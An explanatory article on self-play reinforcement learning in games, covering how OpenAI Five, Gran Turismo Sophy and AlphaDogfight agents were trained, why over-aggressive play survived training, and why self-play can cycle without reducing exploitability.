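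OpenAI thought it could fix these problems by adding them to training, as it had with the early wand. It did not expect this to be enough for the five-against-five game, where the agent would have to handle strange situations it had never seen.

### What randomising the game adds

OpenAI took a more general approach by making the training games more varied. Its first agent, in March 2017, beat scripted bots but struggled against people. It began to beat people after OpenAI randomised the health, speed and starting level of units during training. Later, a test player who had been beating the duel bot consistently started to lose after OpenAI increased the randomisation. Neither was a controlled experiment, and OpenAI was improving other parts of the system during the same months.

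OpenAI Five trained with several kinds of random variation:

| What OpenAI varied | How | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Starting statistics | Random changes to each hero's level, gold, armour, speed and other values | Experience of a wider range of situations |
| Heroes | A random line-up for each team | Readiness for any line-up people might choose |
| Items | Random swaps, additions and removals from the standard purchases | Practice against items the agent would not buy itself |
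| Roshan's health | Anything from zero to the normal amount | Learning to attack this powerful neutral monster, which early versions had no chance of killing |
| Lanes | A random choice of the three main paths for each hero, with a penalty for leaving them | Breaking the habit of moving as a group of five |

The lane rule may have been unnecessary, since a later test by Berner and colleagues found little benefit from it. But the random line-ups covered almost every possible combination of heroes. There are about 4.9 million ways to fill two teams from 17 heroes. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play correspond to roughly 500 million games of average length, enough for each combination to come up dozens of times.

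Randomisation does not cover opponents' plans in the same way. The course of a training game, $\tau$, depends on the starting conditions $e$, the agent's policy $\pi$ and the opponent's policy $\pi'$. One can write its probability as

$$P(\tau \mid e, \pi, \pi').$$

Randomisation draws $e$ from a wider range, but $\pi'$ is still the current agent or one of its earlier versions. Unusual conditions can lead the agent to discover new plans, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for using them. But the agent still won't train against an opponent that drags creeps around the map unless some version of the agent has learned to do so. An advantage can remain a problem even when randomisation covers it. Visitors beat the duel bot by buying speed, although it had trained with random speeds.

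Randomly changing a team's items is also likely to weaken it, because OpenAI had chosen the standard purchases carefully. The agent therefore met unusual items mostly when opponents had no particular plan for them, whereas Pajkatt had a plan for his wand. Even so, Berner and colleagues report that the final agent did well against people who bought a wide variety of items.

### The two losses at The International

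People can adapt quickly to an agent's style, as the professional Dota 2 team Team Secret showed against OpenAI Five in August 2018. In a private match on 9 August, Secret lost the first game in 17 minutes, then won the next two in 49 and 39 minutes. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* quotes a post by Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who wrote that OpenAI Five had won the first game while Secret was adjusting to its style. OpenAI Five could not make a lasting adjustment to Secret. Three games are too few to rule out luck, but a win followed by two losses is what one would expect for OpenAI Five if only its opponent was learning.

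On 22 August OpenAI Five played the Brazilian team paiN Gaming in Vancouver. According to The Register, three of its heroes walked in circles at the start while paiN explored the map. PaiN got the first kill. About a third of the way into the game, OpenAI Five began to win fights and collect more gold. It stayed ahead on kills but gradually lost its towers. PaiN won the final battle, killed OpenAI Five's heroes and destroyed the undefended ancient after 52 minutes. OpenAI wrote that its agent had succumbed to "various high-level strategic pushes", meaning coordinated advances on its buildings.

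The next day OpenAI Five lost to a team of Chinese stars in a 46-minute game in which each side won some of the team fights. The Wire reported that in both games the AI's heroes tended to stay together even when they didn't need to, which left openings that the human teams used. On a large map, a team benefits from spreading out to defend and to watch for the enemy.

This pattern is consistent with a distribution shift. Berner and colleagues write that earlier versions of the agent preferred to move as a group of five and fight any opponents they met. An agent that trains against copies with the same preference gets little practice at stopping a team that avoids fights and takes buildings elsewhere.

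However, these matches also differed from earlier ones in that the opponents were much better and a third party had chosen the line-ups. The agent was also still new to the normal courier rule, though OpenAI did not blame this for the losses. OpenAI's staff had spent the final days before the matches trying risky changes to the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. They later concluded that human intuition under time pressure was a poor way to choose such settings.

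OpenAI wanted to train the agent further, reduce bugs and rely less on hand-written rules. Later results support the case for more training. On 5 October, OpenAI Five played two games against the professional Team Lithium with a line-up from The International and won both, each in more than 48 minutes. After six more weeks of training, the agent could therefore win long games with such a line-up, although Lithium may have been easier to beat than the teams in Vancouver.

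Some of the agent's strangest behaviour in Vancouver may have had little to do with unfamiliar opponents. Against paiN, the agent's heroes kept lingering outside the lair of a monster called Roshan. Killing Roshan brings gold and an item that revives a hero, but waiting nearby gives the other team time to attack towers. The randomised training may have caused this behaviour, but that is only a guess. In training games Roshan sometimes had almost no health, so the heroes could kill it quickly, whereas in a normal game it starts at full health.

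The Register and The Wire also reported that OpenAI Five used powerful spells on weak targets or when few enemies were nearby. Such spells take a long time to recharge, so people usually save them. But the version that beat OG also used them more readily than people do, so this habit alone can't explain the defeats.

### Four days against the public

WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG also tried unfamiliar play, opening its April 2019 match against OpenAI Five with an unorthodox line-up and tactics such as cutting off waves of creeps. OG killed three heroes in quick succession about five minutes in, and the agent's estimate of its own chances dropped. But OpenAI Five won that game in 38 minutes and the next in 21.

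Afterwards OG's N0tail said that his team would certainly win at least one game out of five, and would win very reliably if it could play 50. The blogger Irpan, who quotes this interview, adds that N0tail saw exploitable flaws in how the agent dealt with vision (which parts of the map each side can see). Irpan expected the public to find a trick that would work because it differed enough from the training games.

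From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI opened the system to the public in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. In competitive mode, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games. OpenAI Five won 7,215, or 99.4%, and lost 42 to 29 teams.

The human team abandoned 3,140 of the games that OpenAI counted as wins, sometimes right after choosing heroes. Without these games, the win rate is

$$\frac{7{,}215-3{,}140}{7{,}257-3{,}140}=\frac{4{,}075}{4{,}117}\approx 99.0\%.$$

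Players often left because they were losing, so excluding abandoned games probably understates OpenAI Five's record. Counting them all as wins overstates it, since some players left for technical or personal reasons, but the two methods give similar records.

Everyone in the Arena played against the same frozen policy. During the event, nadipity, a member of the OpenAI Five team, hosted a question-and-answer session on Reddit and passed on a colleague's explanation that the Arena games did not feed into training. With OpenAI's methods, they would hardly have mattered, because all the Arena games up to that point contained less play than about one minute of self-play training, and a human victory would have been one game among millions between copies of the agent.

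The human players did keep learning. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games and just over six hours. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* adds that only three teams won in the first 1,000 games. If each of them had won once by then, people won 0.3% of the first 1,000 games and 0.6% of the rest. Learning could explain this increase, but three wins are too few to be sure it was real.

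The wins were also very unevenly spread. According to GamesBeat, the teams that won at least once had a win rate of 24%, and one team won ten games. The 24% overstates how good these teams were, because it leaves out equally good teams that were unlucky and never won. The ten wins are harder to attribute to luck, because a team with only the average human chance of 0.6% in each game would almost certainly not have won that many.

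WIN.gg describes streaks of three to ten wins against OpenAI Five. A team with an even chance in every game would win all of a given ten games with probability $1/2^{10}$, about 1 in 1,000. If the ten wins did come in a row, the team had probably found a way to win more than half of its games, which would mean that OpenAI Five's exploitability was above zero. Estimating how far above zero would also require knowing how many games the team lost.

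It is unclear how the team did it. WIN.gg reports that teams repeated the approaches that had worked for them, but doesn't describe those approaches. Players in the Reddit session suggested split-pushing, where heroes attack separate parts of the map at the same time. They also mentioned smoke, an item that hides a group of heroes while they move.

Smoke, which makes heroes invisible, would have exploited a known weakness. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, a report on the August 2018 Benchmark match, noted that opponents could easily escape by turning invisible. The agent also often placed its wards, which reveal part of the map, in awkward spots. Eight months later, one of its developers said in the session hosted by nadipity that warding was still much worse than the team had expected and had probably been better at the Benchmark.

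The winners were also unusually good players. According to GamesBeat, 115 people beat OpenAI Five in competitive mode, and their average rating was 6,500. In June 2018, OpenAI had placed a rating of 5,500 at the 99th percentile. The winners may have won partly by playing ordinary Dota 2 very well, without a special trick.

The Arena is good evidence that OpenAI Five had no weakness that ordinary players could easily find and use. Players worked together to catalogue its faults, so an easy trick would probably have spread quickly. Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that affects hand-written game bots.

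The Arena result is much weaker evidence about how the agent would do against the best possible opponent. The teams played an average of only 2.3 games each, compared with the 50 that N0tail wanted, and the event closed after four days. The overall win rate could also hide a serious weakness. If one team had known a way to win every time and used it in 30 more games, OpenAI Five would still have won about 99% of all games in the Arena.

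### Playing alongside people

OpenAI Five also met unfamiliar behaviour from human teammates, since it had trained only alongside copies of itself. OpenAI had considered a match with mixed teams for The International in 2018, but assumed that it would require special training. When OpenAI showed such a match in April 2019 without that training, its staff were surprised by how well it worked. Sheever, a Dota 2 presenter, said that one of her computer-controlled teammates had died trying to help her after she made a bad decision. OpenAI reported 35,466 cooperative games during the Arena (Packt Hub, 2019).

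This is evidence of generalisation, because people move and fight differently from copies of OpenAI Five. The agent receives its allies' positions and health as inputs, whoever controls them, so it can respond to a teammate's actions without recognising the teammate as human. It is hard to tell how well it did so, because testers reported feeling supported and having fun, which doesn't measure how much strength a team loses when people replace some of the copies. During the Arena, the developers said in the Reddit session that they had not yet fully studied how the agent's behaviour changed in mixed teams.

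A teammate is also an easier test than an opponent. Human teammates may do things the agent has never seen, but they are trying to help the team win. An opponent who knows of a weakness will try to steer every game towards it. An agent can therefore do well with human teammates and still lose repeatedly to one well-prepared team.

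## Why can over-aggressive play survive training?

According to Berner and colleagues, early versions of OpenAI Five looked for large fights, attacking as a group instead of collecting gold and experience for later. They could win in less than 20 minutes if the fights went well, but if the other team avoided fighting early on, OpenAI Five fell far behind, could not recover and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes.

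The lengths of OpenAI Five's games fit this description. Berner and colleagues list twelve major games up to August 2018, of which OpenAI Five won seven and lost five. Its longest win took 31 minutes and 33 seconds, while its shortest loss took 35 minutes and 47 seconds. The human team surrendered in five of the seven wins, which shortened those games, and weaker teams tend to lose faster anyway. From October 2018, however, OpenAI Five won all twelve games on the list, three of which lasted longer than that shortest loss.

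At one stage, the heroes also came to prefer staying together in a single lane and fighting anyone who came along. This brought quick rewards, but the team lost the gold and experience in the other two lanes. Berner and colleagues call this a large local minimum. In optimisation, a local minimum is a point where every small change makes the result worse, even though a larger change could improve it. For a group of five, a small change might be to send one hero to another lane. That weakens the group immediately, and the benefit comes only once the other heroes have learned to play without the fifth.

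As training continued, OpenAI Five learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind. It also began to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do. It still relied heavily on group battles, especially to press an advantage. These descriptions are based on comments from human players, and Berner and colleagues caution that the agent's style is hard to analyse rigorously.

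An agent is too aggressive only if more cautious play would win more games against the opponents it will face. Four parts of OpenAI Five's training could have made it too aggressive: its rewards, its reward horizon, a rule about couriers and the opponents it trained against.

### Rewards for fighting

Berner and colleagues publish the full list of events in OpenAI Five's shaped reward, and these entries matter most for fighting:

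| Event | Points | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying one of the outermost towers | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | The hero who gains it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |

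OpenAI gave a 0.6-point penalty for killing an enemy to reduce the total reward, because a kill also brings gold and experience worth far more than 0.6 points. Suppose a kill brings 300 gold and 300 experience. The killer then receives $1.8 + 0.6 - 0.6 = 1.8$ points within moments.

The other team's loss adds to this, because OpenAI subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. The victim's −1 lowers the enemy average by 0.2, so each of the five heroes on the killer's team gains 0.2 points. Not counting the points for lost health, the kill is worth 2.8 points to the team. A win is worth 25 points and an outer tower 11.25, about as much as four kills. The weights therefore did not favour kills at the expense of buildings.

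The subtraction also means that one team's gain is always the other team's loss. When the same policy controls both teams, its expected reward is zero, however often they fight. OpenAI explained in June 2018 that it wanted to stop the agents from finding situations in which both teams could collect points. An agent therefore gained reward from fighting only if it fought better than its opponent.

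Even so, such a reward can favour aggression during learning. In a fight, the agent gains or loses many points within seconds, so it quickly learns which actions helped. The benefit of avoiding a fight builds up slowly, through a little extra gold or a surviving tower, and is harder to trace back to the decision.

OpenAI also reduced the value of all rewards except the one for winning as the game went on, multiplying them by

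$$0.6^{\,t/10},$$

where $t$ is the number of minutes played. Heroes become much more powerful during a game and collect rewards faster, so without this factor training would have focused on the late game. But for an event of the same size, the factor strongly favours early action. A kill in minute 5 counts about 3.6 times as much as an otherwise identical kill in minute 30.

Berner and colleagues trained a small agent without shaped rewards. From watching its games, they concluded that it was less effective at the beginning of a game but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. Group fighting can therefore develop without any reward for kills, although the shaped reward may have led agents to fight in groups earlier in the game. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shaped rewards, because the small agent also trained with a reward horizon of an hour instead of three minutes.

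There is clearer evidence that the shaped reward could hide an improvement. While looking for a bug, a member of OpenAI's team replaced 128 of the network's learned parameters with zeros. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Training had not found this change, and Berner and colleagues believe this is because the shaped reward stayed about the same even though the win rate rose. They don't know why zeros worked so well. Similarly, if a more cautious style of play wins more games but earns no more reward along the way, training may do little to favor it.

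### The reward horizon

An agent that values the next minute much more than the next ten will tend to accept a quick gain even if it has to pay for it later. Reinforcement learning usually controls this with a discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1. A reward one step in the future counts $\gamma$ times as much as an immediate one, a reward two steps away counts $\gamma^2$ times as much, and so on. Berner and colleagues convert this factor into a horizon,

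$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma},$$

where $T$ is the game time between two decisions, about 0.133 seconds. A reward that arrives after a time $t$ is $t/T$ steps away, so its weight is

$$\gamma^{t/T} = \left(1-\frac{T}{H}\right)^{t/T} \approx e^{-t/H}.$$

A later reward must therefore be $e^{t/H}$ times as large as an immediate one to be worth the same. The table shows this factor for a reward ten minutes away.

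| Horizon | Where OpenAI used it | How much larger the later reward must be |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | OpenAI Five at the start | About 22,000 times |
| 180 seconds | Rerun at the start | About 28 times |
| 360 seconds | Rerun later in training | About 5 times |
| 840 seconds | OpenAI Five at the end | About 2 times |

With a horizon of 180 seconds, a certain victory ten minutes away counts for only 0.18 of its 5 points, while the kill in the example above gives the killer 2 points at once. With a horizon of 840 seconds, the same victory counts for 2.45 points, more than the kill.

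The calculation exaggerates the problem because most plans bring some reward before they are complete. A team that avoids a fight to collect gold gets points for the gold within seconds. A team that attacks a tower gets two thirds of the points gradually as the tower loses health. Without such rewards, an agent with a one-minute horizon could hardly have learned anything about the long-term consequences of its decisions.

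To test the effect of the horizon, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several different horizons, including the original one. They then measured how often each new agent beat the one they had started from. Longer horizons led to higher win rates, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank as the horizon grew.

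This shows that the agent could still learn some things with a delayed benefit. The test measured win rates, not how often the agent fought, so it does not show that the benefit came from more cautious play. A very long horizon can't have been essential, since Rerun became much stronger than OpenAI Five with a horizon that never exceeded 360 seconds.

A short horizon may not even encourage group attacks. It makes whatever brings reward soonest more attractive, which could be a fight or the nearest group of creeps. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) explains the final setting as a way of favouring towers and victory over short-term gains, in which it includes both kills and farming, the steady collection of gold from creeps. Similarly, in June 2018 OpenAI saw the agent's willingness to group up and attack towers as a sign of long-term planning, because the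 heroes could have spent that time farming.

### A private courier for every hero

Some of OpenAI Five's aggression was a reasonable response to the rules it trained under. Until August 2018, its heroes had private couriers that kept bringing them healing items, so the heroes could attack towards the enemy's base almost without a break. In the normal game, a hero low on health has to abandon the attack and recover. OpenAI wrote that the extra couriers led the agent to develop its "signature high-pressure playstyle".

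OpenAI Five also gave support heroes more early gold and experience than they usually receive, which suited early attacks. According to OpenAI's June 2018 post, this let the team reach its highest damage sooner and turn an advantage into a fast win. But a team whose strength peaks early needs to win before the other side catches up.

The agent had little training with the normal courier before its two matches at The International, according to Berner and colleagues' list of changes. The training run had produced about 84,000 versions of the network when OpenAI switched to the normal courier, and only about 7,000 more by 26 August, three days after the second match. Over 90% of the training before the matches had therefore taken place under the old rule.

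When the rules change, a policy keeps its old behavior until enough games go badly to change it. The opponents had also learned under the old rule. The current copies had only just begun to adjust, and most of the saved versions in the opponent pool had never played under the single-courier rule. The agent therefore got little practice against teams that could exploit the new rule.

### Opponents that never punish aggression

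Even with ideal rewards and the correct rules, aggressive play can survive if the opponents in training don't exploit its weaknesses. In an invented example, the learner faces two kinds of opponent. Aggressive opponents fight early, while punishers avoid early fights, collect resources elsewhere and win later. The table gives the learner's chance of winning with each style.

| Learner's style | Against an aggressive opponent | Against a punisher |
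|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 50% | 30% |
| Cautious | 45% | 65% |

If punishers make up a share $q$ of the opponents, the learner's overall chances are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{aggressive:}\quad & 0.50(1-q) + 0.30q = 0.50 - 0.20q,\\
\text{cautious:}\quad & 0.45(1-q) + 0.65q = 0.45 + 0.20q.
\end{aligned}$$

Aggressive and cautious play win equally often at $q = 0.125$, so caution wins more games only if more than 12.5% of opponents punish aggression. If 5% do, aggressive play wins 49% of games and cautious play 46%. Training will then favour aggression, even though the aggressive agent would win only 30% of its games against a team of people who knew how to punish it.

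If the current version of OpenAI Five is aggressive, any punishers must be among the older versions, which it met in about 20% of its training games. Punishers would need to make up more than 62.5% of these older opponents to exceed the threshold.

In the example, a punisher beats an aggressive opponent 70% of the time, so self-play against aggressive copies should reward an agent as soon as it tries punishing them. For aggression to survive, the agent must have trouble discovering how to punish it.

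This is plausible in Dota 2 because punishing aggression takes several skills at once. The team has to escape fights, find gold elsewhere on the map, avoid losing too many buildings and then use its greater wealth to win. An agent that has learned only to escape loses its towers. More generally, Berner and colleagues write that if a reward depends on a long and specific series of actions, and any deviation makes things worse, an agent is unlikely to explore the series thoroughly enough to learn it. This would make aggressive play a local minimum, like the group of five in one lane.

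OpenAI tried to get the agent out of that minimum with random lane assignments. Until a randomly chosen time in the game, heroes lost 0.15 points for each second in the wrong lane. A hero could lose up to 9 points in a minute this way, more than it received for winning. The agent therefore had to try games in which its heroes spread out, and to face opponents who did the same.

The rule helped little, possibly because the local optimum was easier to escape than it had seemed and the other random variations in the training games were enough to get the agent out. This result weakens the idea that OpenAI Five would have remained stuck without special help.

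OpenAI Five later learned to avoid fights when behind, without training on games against people, so self-play can correct at least some over-aggression by itself.

### Did aggression cost OpenAI Five its matches?

The losses of August 2018 seem to fit the explanation well. OpenAI's agent had a style that depended on constant healing, and days after its extra couriers were removed, it lost two long games to teams that took its buildings. OpenAI did not blame the courier change, but it published this judgement on the day of the second loss and so had little time to investigate.

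The private match against Team Secret two weeks earlier provides better support for OpenAI's view. OpenAI Five won one quick game and lost two long ones when every hero still had its own courier, so the pattern of quick wins and long losses existed before the rule changed.

OpenAI Five's loss in the third game of the OpenAI Benchmark match, played the same month and also under the old rule, is poor evidence about its style. The results look similar, with wins after about 22 and 25 minutes and a loss after 36, but the audience had deliberately chosen bad heroes for OpenAI Five in the third game. Before that game began, the agent's own estimate of its chances was 2.9%.

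Some observers also thought the agent had become less aggressive by the time it reached The International. Packt Hub quotes Mike Cook, a researcher at the University of Falmouth, who posted on 23 August that the bots were "a lot less aggressive than before" and seemed worse than at the previous exhibition. He found them very good from moment to moment but bad at large-scale decisions. This was one person's quick impression, but if he was right, the agent may have given up some of its old style before it had learned to win long games under the new rule.

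People do not always recognise when aggression is a mistake. Human players are often cautious when their hero is low on health, but Berner and colleagues report that the final OpenAI Five seemed to judge very precisely when an attack with such a hero was worth the risk. According to the commentator Blitz, the 2017 duel bot played at a fast pace, and people sped up their own one-against-one games to keep up with it.

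It is also hard to say which change made OpenAI Five more restrained. Between its early and final versions, OpenAI lengthened the reward horizon, changed the courier rule, enlarged the network and trained the agent for much longer. It also raised a setting called team spirit from 0.3 to 1. This setting, $\tau$, determines how much of each hero's reward comes from the team's average:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}.$$

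Here $\rho_i$ is what hero $i$ earned individually and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average for its team. In the earlier example, the killer earned 1.8 points for the kill itself. With a team spirit of 0.3, the killer keeps about 1.37 and each teammate receives about 0.11. With a team spirit of 1, all five receive 0.36. A hero then gains as much when a teammate makes the kill as when it does, so it has less reason to take risks to make the kill itself.

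Rerun could help separate these causes, because it used the normal courier rule from the beginning. If its early versions fought as recklessly as OpenAI Five's did, the private couriers can't have been the main reason.

### Gran Turismo Sophy

A racing agent provides a more controlled test of how rewards and opponents affect aggression. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's agent for the game Gran Turismo Sport. Teams of four Sophy cars raced four of the world's best human players twice. The human team won 86 points to 70 on 2 July 2021 and lost 104 to 52 on 21 October. AIwire (2022) reports that after the July races, Sophy was faster than the people behind it whenever it got ahead, but it struggled in close traffic.

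Racing officials punish excessive aggression. A driver who causes a collision may receive a penalty and have to slow down. But the rules are vague and officials consider the circumstances, so a program can't easily determine whether the agent was to blame.

Sophy was not aggressive enough at first. Wurman and colleagues found that rewarding it only for progress around the track did not teach it to win. Behind a fast opponent, it learned to follow and collect this reward without risking a crash. They therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing ground to them.

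To keep Sophy from hitting other cars, its developers first tried penalties that depended on who was at fault. But as they tried to assign blame more accurately, officials and test drivers increasingly found the resulting agents much too aggressive. The developers then penalised Sophy for every collision, regardless of fault, and added further penalties for the kinds most likely to be unacceptable. On the fastest track, raising the general penalty made the agent very timid, so they used an extra penalty for unsporting collisions instead.

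Self-play against identical copies was not enough to prepare Sophy to race people. The copies all brake at the same point, so an agent that has raced only them is never penalized for following too closely. A person may brake slightly earlier before a difficult corner than Sophy would, and the agent then runs into the car in front and receives a penalty.

Wurman and colleagues therefore trained Sophy against a mix of opponents, including agents from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in AI, so its training was only partly self-play. To see what the mix contributed, they trained alternative versions and raced them against copies of the October agent, recording team scores and questionable collisions. A version trained only against the built-in AI was too aggressive, and one trained against an aggressive opponent was less competitive. Removing parts of the collision penalty also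 made the agent notably more aggressive.

These tests are much better evidence than the history of OpenAI Five because they changed the opponents or the penalties and used the October agent for comparison. They show that both rewards and opponents can determine how aggressive an agent becomes. They can't explain the whole improvement between July and October, since the team also enlarged the network and changed other parts of the training.

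Some aggression remained even in the version that won. At the start of a race on the Sarthe track, eight Sophy cars could get through the first corners fairly smoothly, but when people were in the race, the cars always bumped each other a fair amount. The team used a specially selected policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one afterward. In October, the leading Sophy car still collided with a human driver in the first corners and fell to last place, though it recovered and won. Sophy's team received two penalties for excessive contact in that race, and the human team one penalty and two warnings.

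Sophy also kept making two tactical errors. On a straight, it overtook at the first opportunity, which sometimes left the other driver enough room to pass it again. It also fought to overtake opponents who would soon have to slow down for a penalty, when it could have waited and passed them easily.

A short reward horizon may have contributed to both errors. Sophy made ten decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.9896, which gives a horizon of

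$$H = \frac{0.1}{1-0.9896} \approx 9.6 \text{ seconds}.$$

A reward 30 seconds away would have to be about 23 times as large as an immediate one to have the same discounted value. But Wurman and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the second error may have a simpler cause. The inputs they list for nearby cars are position, velocity and acceleration. If Sophy had no information about an opponent's pending penalty, it could not have predicted that waiting would be better.

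### The AlphaDogfight trials

Simulated air combat offers a similar case, but the evidence is much weaker. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, run for the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, eight teams entered programs for one-against-one dogfights. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event, reported that the winning program, from the company Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 on 20 August 2020. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), the program had spent three days "playing chicken" with computer-controlled jets before it met the pilot.

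The phrase suggests a very aggressive style, but it is a journalist's description, not a measurement. The 5–0 victory also gives no reason to think the style was a mistake, since the pilot never exploited it.

This evidence also doesn't show that Heron won because of self-play. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how APL used self-play to train its own most advanced agents. They trained against saved earlier versions, facing the more skilled ones more often. APL gave its agents to the eight teams as practice opponents, and the teams developed their own programs.

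DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards often encourage behaviour the designers did not intend, and that they can keep an agent from finding the best policy because the designers have already specified part of the solution. Instead of shaping rewards, APL started its agents on easier versions of the task and moved them towards the full dogfight whenever they reached a target win rate. This reduces the risk of rewarding the wrong kind of aggression, but it does not help if none of the saved opponents can exploit that aggression.

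## Why does more self-play not remove every weakness?

Over-aggressive play can survive if no opponent in training punishes it. In some games, it is reasonable to hope that longer training will eventually produce opponents that punish every weakness, so that the agent loses them all. In other games, an agent can beat each of its earlier versions in turn without ever becoming harder to exploit.

### When beating the last version means progress

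Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if every agent $v$ has a rating $f(v)$ and the expected result of a match is the difference between the two ratings:

$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

In such a game, a new version that beats the last one has a higher rating, so it also beats every version that the last one could beat. Self-play relies on this because it compares each new version mainly with the last one.

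An agent can keep beating its previous version without becoming harder to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always switches to the best response to its last version moves from rock to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it by the largest possible margin, but the agent's exploitability stays at 1. If its developer added rating points for each win, the rating would rise forever. OpenAI's TrueSkill ratings were harder to inflate in this way because they came from games against a fixed set of 83 agents.

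Real learning algorithms change a policy gradually, but small steps don't solve the problem. Suppose the share of each option grows or shrinks at a percentage rate equal to its average payoff against the current policy. If the policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, rock scores $s-p$, paper scores $r-s$ and scissors scores $p-r$. Therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log(r\,p\,s) = (s-p)+(r-s)+(p-r) = 0,$$

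and the product $r\,p\,s$ never changes. For the player who chose rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each, the product is 0.036. For the even mixture it is about 0.037, so this player can never get there. It circles the even mixture instead, and its exploitability moves between about 0.06 and 0.11 however long it trains. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, a preprint on self-play in two-player zero-sum games, describes this orbit as a classical result. With steps of a finite size, the policy can even spiral outwards.

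### Learning against the average of past play

In each round of fictitious play, an older method, the learner chooses the best response to the average of all earlier rounds, not just to the last one. In the table, the learner starts with rock and switches if another option is equally good.

| Round | Choice | Rock, paper and scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
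| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 0.17 |
| 7 | Rock | 2, 2, 3 | 0.14 |
| 8 | Rock | 3, 2, 3 | 0.13 |
| 9 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | 0.11 |
| 30 | Paper | 10, 11, 9 | 0.03 |
| 300 | Paper | 100, 101, 99 | 0.003 |

Before round 4, for example, the learner has played rock once and paper twice. Against that mix, paper and scissors both average a third of a point per game, so it switches to scissors.

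The average approaches one third for each option, at a speed that depends on the rule for ties. If the learner kept its current option in a tie, it would stay with each option for longer and longer, and after 19 rounds the average would have an exploitability of 0.21 instead of 0.05.

The latest choice never settles under either rule. It is always a single option, so an opponent who knows it wins every game, whether in round 1 or round 300.

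### The average can converge while the latest policy does not

Average-iterate convergence means that the average of all the policies approaches an equilibrium, while last-iterate convergence means that the newest policy does. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that the classical results on self-play are mostly about average-iterate convergence.

A short calculation shows why. Let $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ be the successive policies in a symmetric zero-sum game, and let $\bar\pi_T$ be a player who picks one of them at random before each game. Then

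$$\text{exploitability}(\bar\pi_T) = \max_\sigma \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(\sigma, \pi_t).$$

The right-hand side is also the learner's regret, which is how much more it would have scored per game if it had used the best single strategy $\sigma$ throughout. Its actual average score was 0 because it was playing copies of itself. If an algorithm's regret shrinks to zero, so does the exploitability of the average policy. The last policy contributes only one of the $T$ terms, so it can remain very exploitable.

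Savcı points out that developers of deep-learning agents normally keep the last network. Berner and colleagues describe OpenAI Five's training as similar in spirit to fictitious play, but they used the latest policy instead of an average. OpenAI Five also played against its newest policy in about 80% of its games, whereas the newest policy makes up 0.1% of the average opponent after 1,000 rounds of fictitious play. The classical guarantee for fictitious play therefore does not cover OpenAI Five.

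There are still good reasons to use the latest network. An equal average of OpenAI Five's history would include the versions that wandered aimlessly around the map, so it would lose many games that the latest version wins. It would also require storing every network. Averaging the parameters takes less storage, but the resulting network does not, in general, play the average of the original networks' strategies. Straka and colleagues' averaged network for Generals.io played better than their newest one, but this guarantee does not apply to it either.

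### Splitting a game into skill and cycles

Most games are neither purely transitive nor purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part:

$$\phi(v,w) = \underbrace{f(v)-f(w)}_{\text{transitive}} + \underbrace{c(v,w)}_{\text{cyclic}}.$$

The rating $f(v)$ is agent $v$'s average result against the field. The cyclic part is the remainder of the results that the ratings don't explain. It averages to zero over the field for every agent, so any advantage it gives against some opponents is balanced by a disadvantage against others.

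Suppose agents A, B and C have ratings of 0.2, 0 and −0.2, and there is also a cycle in which A has an edge over B, B over C and C over A.

| Match | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.2 | 0.5 | A wins by 0.7 |
| B against C | 0.2 | 0.5 | B wins by 0.7 |
| C against A | −0.4 | 0.5 | C wins by 0.1 |

C is the weakest agent on average but beats A, the strongest. If self-play starts at C and always moves to an agent that beats the last one, it goes to B, then to A, and then back to C. The first two steps increase average strength, and the third undoes both gains. If the cyclic part were 0.3 instead of 0.5, A would beat C by 0.1 and self-play would stop at A. So the cyclic part is a problem only if it is large compared with the differences in skill.

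Whether agents appear to form a ranking or a cycle depends on which agents are compared. Someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that seems to lose to everyone may belong to a cycle that is only partly visible. A developer who compares an agent only with its own past versions can't rule out such a cycle.

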